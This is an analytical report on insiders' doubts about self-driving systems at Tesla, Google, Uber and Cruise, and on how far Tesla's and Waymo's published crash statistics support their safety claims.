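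Elon Musk, by contrast, had told investors in January 2025 that the technology was a general solution that didn't need high-precision maps of a locality. He has often dismissed Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, for mapping each city before it opens there. San Francisco's Sunset District had also received special attention before Austin. Peterson reports in The Information that Tesla's Autopilot team had noticed problems with FSD there, and suggests that the company's success could depend on perfecting the software in places like it.

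Local preparation doesn't make a car dangerous. Carscoops finds the labellers' account partly reassuring, since it would be more alarming if Tesla weren't studying failures and annotating difficult streets. That seems right for passengers in Austin. But the preparation makes Austin's record a poor guide to how the same software would drive in a city where nobody had done this work. It is also bad news for owners who hope an update will let their cars drive themselves anywhere.

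Four former Tesla employees told Reuters that such labour-intensive work couldn't be repeated on a broad scale, and four of its sources thought safe expansion could take years. Labellers know how many hours a route took, so their view of the cost is useful, but they know less about how quickly that cost might fall. Musk said in 2021 that he wanted the system to label its own data, with people only checking the results, and Tesla has since automated more of the process.

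Reuters reporters faced long waits for robotaxis in Dallas and Houston. One managed to get three rides in Dallas, and each left him about 15 minutes' walk from his destination, although the destination was inside the area Tesla advertised. These findings fit the labellers' claim that the cars depend on carefully prepared streets, but a shortage of cars would explain the waits equally well.

### Distrust of Tesla and distrust of FSD

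Some labellers distrusted Tesla for reasons unrelated to how its cars drive. In the 2023 Reuters story about privacy, which The Guardian carried, former employees said that groups of workers had shared videos from customers' cars between 2019 and 2022, including one of a naked man approaching a vehicle. Some of the workers who shared videos as jokes were promoted. Three former employees were troubled by the sharing and two weren't, while some of the others Reuters contacted had seen videos shared only for legitimate work.

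One of them joked about never buying a Tesla "after seeing how they treated some of these people". This is not evidence about the software, although a headline could accurately present it as an insider who won't drive the company's cars. The San Mateo office also let labellers win the use of a company car for a day or two. Some winners were nervous in the car because they knew how much its cameras could record.

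The two kinds of distrust are harder to separate in the 2026 interviews. A labeller might doubt FSD after seeing a car fail to detect someone on a crossing, or doubt Musk after spending weeks preparing a route for an event and then hearing him describe a car that could go anywhere. Both labellers might give the same answer when asked whether they would ride, and one who no longer believes the company will probably judge the next bad clip more harshly.

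Reuters didn't report whether the nine would ride in a Waymo, or whether they would use FSD themselves with their hands on the wheel. The answers would have helped explain their views. A labeller who refused every driverless car would be expressing a general fear, much like the majority in AAA's polls. One who would take a Waymo but not a Tesla robotaxi would be making a more specific claim about Tesla or its software. One who used FSD as a driver but wouldn't sit in the back seat would be trusting the car about as far as Tesla's instructions allow.

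## What have engineers and managers believed, and did it change what was released?

Engineers and managers have repeatedly doubted their own companies' systems, but in the best-documented cases their doubts seldom delayed a release. Google, the clearest exception, gave up a driver-assistance system because the employees testing it trusted it too much. At Tesla and Uber, executives who wanted to move faster mostly overruled the doubters.

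The evidence includes Google's own account of its trial, a regulator's memo, internal emails and a law firm's report. The rest is journalism that relies heavily on unnamed employees, many of whom described arguments they had lost.

### Google's commuters

In autumn 2012, Google employees from outside the self-driving team volunteered to try the company's software, according to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). They drove a Lexus to the motorway, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and that they had to be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to pay attention and knew a camera was filming them.

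Everyone who tested Google's system said it made the commute less tiring, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner afterwards. But cameras recorded one man turning round at 65 mph to look for his laptop on the back seat. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports that other testers napped, put on makeup or played with their phones at up to 56 mph. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that the company dropped driver assistance a couple of days after a tester napped.

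Google also considered how long people take to take back control. Waymo cites one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to do this safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. At 65 mph, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds and nearly 500 metres in 17.

Krafcik's account is second-hand, since he joined the company in 2015, and Waymo's own post doesn't mention a nap. The post also gives another reason for the decision, that a car with no driver could help people who can't drive. Waymo benefits from the story too, because its rivals sell the kind of system it abandoned. Google had called its version "AutoPilot", according to Business Insider. But Waymo showed the videos to reporters, so there is little doubt about the inattention.

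Google's managers doubted that people could supervise software this good, though they don't seem to have thought the software itself was especially bad. They had footage of testers to support the doubt, but a satisfaction survey of the same testers would have supported a release.

### Arguments inside Tesla

Tesla released the kind of system that Google had abandoned. For a 2021 investigation, which Deccan Herald reprinted, The New York Times interviewed 19 people who had worked on Autopilot over the previous decade. They all asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, didn't respond to questions.

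Some of the disputes were about what Tesla told buyers. Before the 2014 launch, some engineers objected to the name "Autopilot" as misleading and suggested "Copilot". Executives led by Musk chose "Autopilot" anyway. In October 2016 Musk announced that all new Teslas had the hardware needed for "full self driving", which surprised the engineering team. Sterling Anderson, who then led Autopilot, told sales and marketing staff not to call the cars autonomous or self-driving, but Tesla soon made "full self driving" its standard term.

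*Elon Musk Rolled Out Autopilot Despite Engineers' Safety Concerns, Says Report*, a Slashdot post relaying a 2017 Wall Street Journal report, links that marketing to several departures, including Anderson's. Anderson later started Aurora, which develops self-driving vehicles, so he can't have been against automation in general.

Other disputes were about hardware. In mid-2015 Hal Ockerse, an engineering manager, asked for a chip and other components to monitor Autopilot's hardware and back it up if part of it failed. According to two people who knew about the meeting, Musk refused because this would slow the project down, and berated Ockerse for suggesting it. Ockerse soon left. No evidence has emerged to show whether the missing backup caused a crash.

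Musk disliked the look of the radar, which sat in an open hole at the front of the car, and told engineers to cover it with a rubber seal. Some employees warned that the seal could trap snow and ice. Tesla went ahead without testing it in winter weather, customers complained that the radar had stopped working, and the company fixed the problem. Cold weather was enough to show that the employees were right, whereas a fault that causes one crash in millions of miles might take years to show up.

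### Cameras and radar

The longest argument was about whether cameras alone were enough. Musk reasoned that people drive with two eyes, so a car should be able to drive with cameras. Eight former Autopilot engineers told The New York Times that this analogy was deeply flawed. Some employees wanted radar and other sensors to help the car in heavy rain, snow and bright sunshine.

Other engineers agreed with Musk, arguing that radar was sometimes wrong and that its data was hard to reconcile with the cameras'. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to use one reading and ignore the other. The car could brake for nothing if the software uses the radar's reading, but the radar serves no purpose at that moment if its reading is ignored. Radar didn't save Joshua Brown, who died in Florida in 2016. His Tesla had both radar and a camera, but on Autopilot it failed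 to recognise a lorry crossing in front of it.

Tesla stopped fitting radar to new cars in May 2021. Musk said the company had tested the effect on safety but gave no details. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*, a summary of Washington Post reporting, says a significant number of engineers tried to warn him. According to Gizmodo, some people who spoke to the Post blamed the missing radar for a rise in "phantom braking", when a car brakes hard for no visible reason. But many more owners were using FSD by then, so complaints could have risen even if each car braked no more often.

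Later events give the doubters some support. By May 2026, US regulators were investigating at least nine crashes and other incidents, one of them fatal, in which FSD had failed in conditions such as fog or sun glare, according to Reuters. The engineers had worried about these conditions. The investigations don't establish that radar would have prevented any of the incidents, and Amnon Shashua, whose company Mobileye used to supply Tesla, thought a camera-only system could ultimately work.

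Musk also had a moral argument for moving quickly. Slashdot cites a CNN report that he considered certain concerns negligible compared with the number of lives Autopilot could save. To use invented numbers, if a system prevented 100 deaths a year and caused ten, delaying it for a year would result in a net 90 more deaths, and an engineer who looked only at the ten would be making a mistake.

This argument needs evidence that the system prevents the 100 deaths, which was part of what people disagreed about. It is also a poor answer to most of the engineers' requests. A less misleading name would have delayed nothing and might have prevented some of the ten deaths. The argument is stronger against Ockerse's backup hardware, which would have taken time to add.

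### "Engineering reality"

In January 2021, Musk told investors he was highly confident that Teslas would drive themselves more reliably than a human that year. On 9 March, officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked CJ Moore, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, about such claims. Miguel Acosta, head of the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, wrote in a memo afterwards that, according to Moore, a tweet by Musk didn't match "engineering reality". The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) reports that the legal advocacy group PlainSite obtained and published the memo.

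The memo is an official's summary of a call, so the wording may not be Moore's. But Acosta identified him by name and wrote the memo at the time for his own department, so it is better evidence than an anonymous recollection years later. Tesla representatives on the call explained that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement. They couldn't say whether improvement at that rate would lead to a fully self-driving car by the end of the year.

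According to *Elon’s tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ*, a copy of the memo on an owners' forum, the car would have to drive one or two million miles per driver intervention to reach a higher level of automation. The 824 cars in Tesla's city-streets pilot had driven about 153,000 miles in total. Even if no driver had intervened, Tesla could have ruled out only rates above about one intervention per 51,000 miles.

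Moore was right about the date, since FSD was still a Level 2 system in 2026. But he wasn't telling the DMV that it was too dangerous to use under supervision. Tesla also had a good reason to describe the car modestly to the DMV. California requires a permit to test cars at Level 3 or above, so agreeing with Musk's tweets would have caused the company more trouble.

The conversation didn't slow the release. Tesla was about to expand the pilot to around 1,600 participants that same week. In April Acosta wrote to Tesla's lawyer, urging the company to tell the public clearly what Autopilot could do. By August even Musk was calling FSD "not great", though he said the team was working to improve it as fast as possible.

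### The warnings at Uber

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group of Uber's self-driving unit, emailed the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, and six other executives and lawyers. Five days later, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. The Information, which published the email that December, reports that Miller warned that the software was dangerous and that safety drivers were badly trained and kept their jobs after repeated mistakes.

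Miller wrote that Uber had damaged a car about once every two days that February, and that its vehicles "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Comparing this with the American average of one police-recorded crash per 500,000 miles would be too harsh on Uber, because the police never hear about most scrapes. Miller made a better comparison with Waymo, where he had worked. He wrote that Waymo might have grounded its entire fleet for weeks if one of its vehicles had behaved the same way, road.cc reports.

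He also urged the unit to build "a culture rooted in safety", according to Fortune (2018). The Information checked his claims with current and former employees. The Verge's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018) argues that his proposed solutions could have prevented the crash.

Miller wasn't the only one to complain. A couple of days before the crash, a lead safety driver sent Meyhofer a long list of grievances, Business Insider reported after interviewing seven current and former employees and reading internal documents. The main one was that Uber now put one person in each car instead of two. Meyhofer had little time to respond to either email before the crash, so his failure to act doesn't prove he would have ignored them. But several employees said he was frustrated by people he saw as naysayers.

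Uber's engineers acted on their doubts about the software in November 2017, when several of them announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They gave safety as the reason. The software couldn't reliably tell a real emergency from a false one, and a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. They reasoned that in a real emergency the safety driver would already have taken over.

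The engineers trusted the software less, so they relied more on the safety driver. At about the same time, Uber's managers were removing the second person from each car, which left the driver with extra logging. One software engineer compared this logging to looking at a phone for 10 to 15% of the time. Each decision had a rationale, but together they reduced the car's protection.

Besides safety, the engineers may have wanted a smoother ride. Two days before their email, the product team had asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a planned year-end demonstration. Managers were also preparing a ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who they feared might close the unit. One employee pointed out that a car that can't brake hard gives a smoother ride. The email supports the safety explanation, but the timing makes ride comfort a plausible motive too.

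All the employees Business Insider interviewed said engineers knew the software had trouble recognising objects or predicting their paths, including those of pedestrians. Investigators later found that the system couldn't classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crossing, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The employees spoke months after Herzberg's death, so hindsight may have affected what they remembered. Miller's email avoids this problem because he sent it before the crash.

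Uber's managers could respond quickly when they experienced a problem themselves. Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture* reports that one day in December 2017, the car kept braking violently for people on the pavement. Ryan Kelley, a safety driver, became too ill to continue. He says the safety manager, Rob Shoup, accused the drivers of faking it, which Uber denies. Shoup then went out in the car, experienced the braking and took drivers off that route until engineers had fixed it. Uber fired Kelley about a month later for failing to report that the car had rolled through a stop sign. Kelley believes he was fired for raising safety concerns.

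After the crash that killed a pedestrian, Uber grounded its fleet. When it returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in any car travelling above 25 mph and required new features to pass tests on a closed track first. Khosrowshahi told staff "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. The safety drivers had wanted a second person in the car before the crash.

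Another manager later sent Khosrowshahi a 1,500-word email complaining that the car didn't drive well and warning of a disaster, The Information reported. By then the car couldn't go more than half a mile without a problem. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, Anderson's company, in December 2020.

### A letter about Cruise

In May 2022 someone who claimed to work for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, wrote anonymously to the California Public Utilities Commission, The Wall Street Journal later reported. The writer thought Cruise was launching too early. The writer said that its cars regularly got stuck and blocked the street, and that employees who didn't think the service was ready were afraid to admit it. In June the commission allowed Cruise to charge passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco.

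On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as an impact from the side, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the dragging.

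Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In a report published in January 2024, the lawyers found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise's staff had relied on a video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and they didn't describe the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but they didn't conclude that employees had meant to deceive anyone.

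The letter's writer complained about cars that stopped and wouldn't move, whereas this car did its worst damage by moving when it should have stayed still, so the crash doesn't prove the letter right. The lawyers' findings fit the writer's broader complaint about the company better, since people inside Cruise knew something that regulators needed to hear and didn't tell them. Cruise's driverless cars came off the road because of the crash and how the company handled it, well over a year after the letter.

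### The engineer who had read the crash data

A former Tesla engineer interviewed by Reuters in 2026 had reviewed the company's crash data for years. The engineer called Tesla's safety claims "bullshit" and advised people not to trust Musk on them. An engineer in that job would have seen crash totals, which the labellers never saw.

Reuters also checked Tesla executives' claim that a car on FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. Tesla had compared only those of its crashes in which an airbag went off with all US crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are much less severe. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the US road-safety regulator, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups. He found that Teslas using the company's driver-assistance systems travelled about three times as far between such crashes as the average vehicle.

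Even that figure probably overstates Tesla's safety. Tesla's cars were 4.1 years old on average, against 12.8 for all US vehicles, and newer cars of every make have more safety features. Tesla also counted a crash only if the system was on or had been switched off in the previous five seconds, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. The figure is also for cars with a human supervising them.

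The engineer therefore seems to have been right that the claim was inflated. That doesn't mean a supervised Tesla is more dangerous than an ordinary car, and Benedetti's analysis can't show whether it is. The engineer's quoted remarks are about Tesla's statistics and Musk, not about whether to ride in the car.

It is unclear whether the engineer raised the problem inside Tesla or whether anyone listened. In November 2025 the company stopped including Autopilot's mostly motorway miles in the comparison and reduced its claim to seven times safer, but it still compared crashes counted by airbag deployment with crashes counted by towing. At that month's shareholder meeting, Musk said Tesla would let drivers text at the wheel within a month or two, after looking closely at the safety statistics, but six months later it still hadn't. Someone at Tesla may have looked at the statistics and objected,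 in which case doubt did change what was released, without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

### Insiders who trusted their systems

Many insiders have trusted the cars enough to ride in them. Of the 824 vehicles in Tesla's city-streets pilot in March 2021, 753, or more than nine in ten, were in the employee part of the programme. These employees drove FSD on public roads when few customers could. Some may have felt obliged to, and early access was probably also a perk, but Tesla's staff don't seem to have avoided the product.

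Engineers have also taken physical risks to test their work. In *Inside the rise of the Elon Musk lieutenant leading Tesla's self-driving gamble*, Lewey Geselowitz, who used to work on Autopilot, remembered Ashok Elluswamy, then head of its software, driving around the office car park with a group of engineers and almost hitting walls on purpose. They wanted to see whether the car would recognise obstacles without the sensors Tesla was giving up. They were looking for where the system failed, not trusting it blindly, and they did so at low speed with a driver ready to brake.

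In 2016, Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, said its car had stopped for a cyclist he was convinced he would have hit (Vanian, 2016, *How Google Tests Self-Driving Cars*). He also described a Porsche-owning employee who thought the project was "stupid" and joined the trial only because he liked gadgets. After using the car for a while, the man didn't want to give it back and had decided that he and most other people were terrible drivers.

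Urmson was promoting his own project and presumably chose the incident because the car did well. The Porsche owner's change of mind is also less reassuring than it sounds, because he was one of the employees who grew more enthusiastic as they used the car, a group that included the people who stopped watching the road.

Hans von Ohain, a Tesla employee who died in a crash in Colorado in 2022, is the most serious example of an insider who may have trusted the technology too much. Mukherjee and colleagues list his crash among those that intensified regulators' scrutiny of driver assistance. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that he was a recruiter who used FSD regularly. His widow said that the car could be jerky, but that they had accepted this as part of helping a new technology learn.

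It isn't certain that FSD was driving. A friend who survived the crash said it was, but Musk said the car had never downloaded the software, and the fire destroyed the data that could have settled the question. Von Ohain's blood alcohol was also more than three times the legal limit, so if FSD was on, he was relying on it when he was in no condition to supervise it. As a recruiter, he may have been loyal to Tesla, but he probably knew little more about the software than an enthusiastic owner would.

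### Who speaks for the driver during development?

Google stopped because its managers saw what drivers did with the system. At other companies, the people who study drivers may not take part in engineers' decisions. *Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with ten professionals from Swedish companies, including Volvo and the safety supplier Autoliv. Half specialized in human factors, which covers the physical, mental and social limits on how people use a machine. Most of the others were engineers.

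Most of the ten said human-factors experts rarely or almost never communicated directly with the engineers who develop the automation. One expert could reach the engineers only through their group leader. Companies mainly used human-factors experts to design displays and controls, and had too few to put one in every team. One company tried to put an interface specialist in every team but didn't have enough of them.

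These companies use agile development, which makes the problem worse. Small teams work in short cycles and decide for themselves what they need to know. An experiment with drivers is slow and expensive by comparison. The Munich team needed about two weeks of repeated drives for each participant, and a programming team might have finished a whole cycle by then. Only a few interviewees mentioned running such experiments, and only for new functions.

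If this is typical, some doubts about drivers never get far enough for an executive to overrule them. An engineer may assume that the driver will take over because nobody on the team knows how often drivers fail to. Uber's engineers made roughly this assumption when they turned off hard braking.

Muhammad and colleagues call their study exploratory, and ten people can't represent an industry. Human-factors experts also have a professional interest in saying that companies need more of them. But the engineers' answers don't contradict the experts'. One engineer said the company was so large, and there was so much information, that there might not be time to absorb it.

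### Why the doubters in these cases so often look right

In most of these cases, the person who had doubts couldn't stop the release. Moore could correct Musk in front of a regulator but not customers, and Miller could only email the people who controlled the fleet. Companies acted fastest when the problem was easy to see or feel, as with Google's videos, Tesla's frozen radar and Shoup's ride in the braking car. Managers could keep disagreeing with a warning about a rare crash until the crash happened.

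That pattern comes from a handful of cases, and journalists didn't choose them at random. Suppose a manager at each of 100 companies testing self-driving cars sends an alarming email, and five of the companies then have a fatal crash. Reporters investigate those five and publish the emails. Readers would conclude that insiders always see disaster coming, although no fatal crash followed 95 of the 100 warnings. Miller's email became public nine months after Herzberg's death. Without the crash, probably no one beyond its seven recipients would have seen it.

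The number of people quoted is also weak evidence of how common doubts were. The New York Times' 19 sources had worked on Autopilot at various times over a decade, and some said that colleagues had supported Musk. Engineers who were happy with the product had less reason to risk talking to a reporter.

In October 2018, seven months after the Tempe crash, Uber surveyed its whole self-driving unit of about 1,100 employees, and Business Insider obtained the results. Of those who answered, 83% thought the unit valued safety in developing the technology and 14% were neutral, so about 3% disagreed. Asked whether they could report safety concerns without retaliation, 82% said they could and 4% said they couldn't.

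The ten current and former employees whom Business Insider interviewed for the same article described a very different place, where people who questioned decisions ended up on a "hit list". Both accounts could be true, because 4% would be about 44 people if everyone answered the survey. The survey may also understate the problem, since people who fear retaliation may not trust their employer's questionnaire. And employees were asked whether the unit valued safety, not whether the car was safe. Uber's staff could have said that the unit valued safety a year earlier, when the engineers thought they were making the car safer by turning off its emergency braking.

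A proper estimate would need to include doubts that proved wrong, such as those of engineers who predicted a crash that never happened or opposed a feature that worked well. Reporters have little reason to look for these doubters, who have little reason to come forward. The closest example in these cases is Google's Porsche owner, whose story is public only because the head of the project told it at a conference.

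## Is insiders' distrust good evidence that a system is unsafe?

Insiders' distrust is good evidence that a system has particular faults, and it can be good evidence that the system isn't ready to drive alone. It is weak evidence that a supervised car crashes more often than an ordinary one, because labellers don't see crash rates. Tesla's published crash rates look much better than you would expect from its labellers' stories.

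Most published rates come from companies describing their own cars. The more independent evidence is an insurers' study of Waymo, the crash reports companies must file with NHTSA, and the agency's open investigations.

### How the figures and the insiders can both be right

Call a failure dangerous if it would cause a crash unless somebody intervened. A supervised car crashes when the driver misses one, so

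crashes per mile = dangerous failures per mile × share of failures the driver misses.

If the software fails dangerously once every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of the failures, the car would crash once per million miles. With nobody watching, it would crash once every 10,000 miles. Americans have a police-recorded crash about once per 500,000 miles, so the car would be twice as safe as average with supervision and 50 times more dangerous without it. A labeller who has watched the failures could therefore sensibly refuse to ride without a driver, even if the company truthfully reports that the supervised car is safer than average.

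Better software may not lower the crash rate. If failures become ten times rarer but drivers grow less vigilant and catch only 90% of them instead of 99%, the car will still crash once per million miles. If drivers catch only 80%, it will crash twice as often.

The formula leaves out crashes that the software doesn't cause, such as when another driver rear-ends the car, and assumes that a driver who intervenes always prevents the crash. But it explains why neither side's evidence refutes the other's. Labellers see failures, whereas crash statistics include only the failures that drivers missed.

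### Why "ten times safer" was wrong

The analysis for Reuters reduced Tesla's "ten times safer" claim to about three times by comparing airbag crashes with airbag crashes. Tesla had compared airbag crashes with crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Some of the remaining advantage is because the Teslas are much newer than the average car.

Tesla says it considered three federal datasets and chose the tow-away data because those crashes were closest in severity to its own. About 72% of the crashes in one alternative involved only property damage, and the other covers only fatal crashes. Matching on severity is a reasonable way to choose a dataset, but it doesn't justify the comparison, because the tow-away data also records whether an airbag went off.

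Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports that FSD has seven times fewer minor collisions. This is not independent support for the claim that it has seven times fewer major ones, because Tesla had no count of minor crashes in other makes of car. It estimated one by applying the ratio of minor to major crashes among manually driven Teslas to the US average for major crashes.

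Much of the seven-fold advantage exists before anyone switches FSD on. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives Tesla's figures from early 2026. Teslas that people drove manually, with features such as automatic emergency braking, went about 2.2 million miles between major collisions, compared with Tesla's figure of 660,000 miles for the US average. That made them look 3.3 times safer than average, but the mismatch between counting crashes by airbag deployment and counting them by towing could account for nearly all of that difference.

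Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before impact. If a driver sees trouble, takes over and crashes six seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual, which lowers FSD's total and raises the total for manual driving. NHTSA's 30-second window has the opposite problem, since it includes drivers who switched the system off for an unrelated reason and then made their own mistake. The number of crashes that FSD contributed to probably lies between the two counts.

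The News International's *Tesla's FSD ‘32,000 lives saved’ claim challenged by experts* (2026) reports that Tesla also used these statistics to help win approval for FSD in the Netherlands. Tesla arrives at its figure of 32,000 lives saved a year by assuming that Teslas with FSD replace every US vehicle, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each Tesla is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

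### The same make of car, with FSD on and off

Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its application to European regulators, contains a better argument than the one the company advertises. It compares FSD with manual driving in Tesla's own cars, by type of road. The manually driven cars have the same kinds of active safety features, such as emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. The table gives the miles driven per crash in which an airbag or similar restraint went off, in North America from January to October 2025.

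| Type of road | Manual driving | FSD (Supervised) | Reduction in crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 4.7 million | 8.5 million | 45% |
| Main through road | 2.2 million | 6.9 million | 69% |
| Busier urban street | 1.3 million | 2.6 million | 50% |
| Local street | 1.0 million | 1.7 million | 40% |

The differences are too large to be due to chance. FSD had 382 of these crashes in 1.9 billion miles, roughly half the 750 or so it would have had at the manual rates for the same mix of roads. If we ignore the type of road, FSD looks 2.5 times as safe, instead of twice as safe, because 63% of its miles were on motorways, compared with 46% of the manual miles.

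Tesla says that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, spent several months auditing the data with it, which makes this comparison more credible than the one on Tesla's website. The comparison is also consistent with the more modest claim that *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, a post on the blog of the vendor Basenor, attributes to Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's software.

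But drivers choose when to use FSD. According to Reuters, research has found that motorists often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic where it feels unsafe. Tesla acknowledges that it didn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its results are associations rather than proof that FSD prevents crashes.

Selective use could make FSD look much safer than it is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one mile in five on a certain type of road is hard and carries five times the crash risk of an easy mile, whether a person or FSD is driving. Someone who drives every mile manually has an average risk of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.8 times the risk of an easy mile. Someone who uses FSD only on the easy miles has a risk of 1 during those miles. FSD would appear to cut the crash rate by 44% even though it prevented no crashes. Real drivers don't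 divide the miles so neatly, and nobody outside Tesla can tell how close they come.

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, lists more than a dozen problems with Tesla's November 2025 report. He calculates that FSD's advantage falls to about 1.8 times when it is compared with Teslas that have active safety features. He thinks a fair comparison could even find that FSD is more dangerous than manual driving. That is possible, but unmeasured differences would have to account for all of a roughly two-fold advantage.

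Some of his objections affect the two comparisons differently. For example, he points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla. This makes Teslas look too safe compared with other makes, but it matters less when comparing FSD with manual driving, because a manually driven Tesla can lose its connection in the same way.

Even if FSD does halve the crash rate, the figures are for a car with a driver supervising it. Tesla itself argues that FSD's safety depends on driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over, as well as on how well the software drives. With FSD on, there was one airbag crash per 5 million miles, compared with about one per 2 million miles for manually driven Teslas. Suppose the software caused all the crashes with FSD on. If drivers caught 99% of its dangerous failures, the car alone would have one of these crashes every 50,000 miles,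 40 times the manual rate. If they caught 90%, it would have one every 500,000 miles, four times the manual rate. Both estimates are too pessimistic because the software didn't cause every crash, but we can't tell from the supervised record which is closer to the truth.

Tesla's European tests don't settle this either. Its engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles on FSD in eight countries without a collision that Tesla blamed on the software. By the earlier calculation, this rules out only rates above about one such collision per 264,000 miles, again with someone supervising.

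### Tesla's claims since May 2026

Tesla still compares FSD with the average driver. Its claim had risen to nine times fewer major collisions by November, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post by a persistent critic of the company. In July, zecar reports, Tesla claimed that FSD in Europe had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving over 65 million kilometres. At the American rate, FSD would have only about eight airbag crashes in that distance, so any European figure for serious crashes would be very uncertain.

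Motorhead argues that FSD is getting worse. In NHTSA's data, airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance rose by 160% on motorways and 186% on other roads between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. But mileage also rose a lot, so these increases alone are weak evidence about safety. The mix of roads also changed, with city and other non-motorway roads going from 36% of FSD's miles to 42% in about a year. At the 2025 rates, that shift would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7% even if the software hadn't changed.

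### A record with no driver to catch mistakes

Waymo's record is more informative about software because nobody in the car is responsible for catching the software's failures. The share of failures missed in the formula is therefore close to one, though remote staff can still advise the car.

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* describes Waymo's September 2026 update. By the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

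Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police reports and mileage in the areas where it operates, then adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Reuters found this approach more rigorous than Tesla's, partly because Waymo accounts for the types of roads its cars use and publishes its methods in peer-reviewed journals.

The reduction in injury crashes is based on a fairly large number of crashes. Waymo says it avoided 841, which implies that it had about 185 and that human drivers would have had about 1,025. The reduction in serious crashes is much less precise. The implied numbers are about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers, and with only three crashes the true reduction could easily be 85% or 99%. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

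The cars also drive empty between fares, when there is nobody inside to injure. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that Waymo, like Tesla, compares new cars full of sensors with an ageing fleet. They think the result mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Such features could explain part of the reduction, since Teslas with active safety features go about 2.6 times as far between major collisions as Tesla's oldest cars, which lack them. But an 82% reduction means going about 5.6 times as far between crashes, so Waymo's advantage is probably too big for newer cars alone to explain.

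IIHS researchers reached a similar conclusion with an independent analysis of 50 million driverless miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer with injuries. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. However, the researchers relied on mileage data that Waymo discloses voluntarily.

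Waymo can have a good crash record and a serious fault. In 2025 the school district in Austin complained that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026). Waymo recalled its software that December, and the NTSB later opened an investigation. A Waymo employee who had complained about school buses would have been right about the fault, but wrong to infer from it that the cars crashed more than people do.

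### Tesla's robotaxis, with and without monitors

Tesla's robotaxis should provide a similar test of its software, but there is much less data. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one per 57,000 miles, and concluded that the robotaxis crashed eight times as often as human drivers. Nearly all of this driving was done with safety monitors on board.

That comparison is unfair to Tesla. Robotaxi companies must report even slight contact, whereas the human figure of one crash per 500,000 miles includes only crashes that the police recorded. The IIHS researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 automated-vehicle crashes they reviewed. If that share applies to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would be reportable, or one per 260,000 miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)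 gives a rate of 4.06 reportable crashes per million miles for human drivers in the areas IIHS studied, or one per 246,000 miles. On this rough estimate, the robotaxis crashed about as often as people do. But chance could easily have made the three crashes one or eight, and a monitor may have prevented others.

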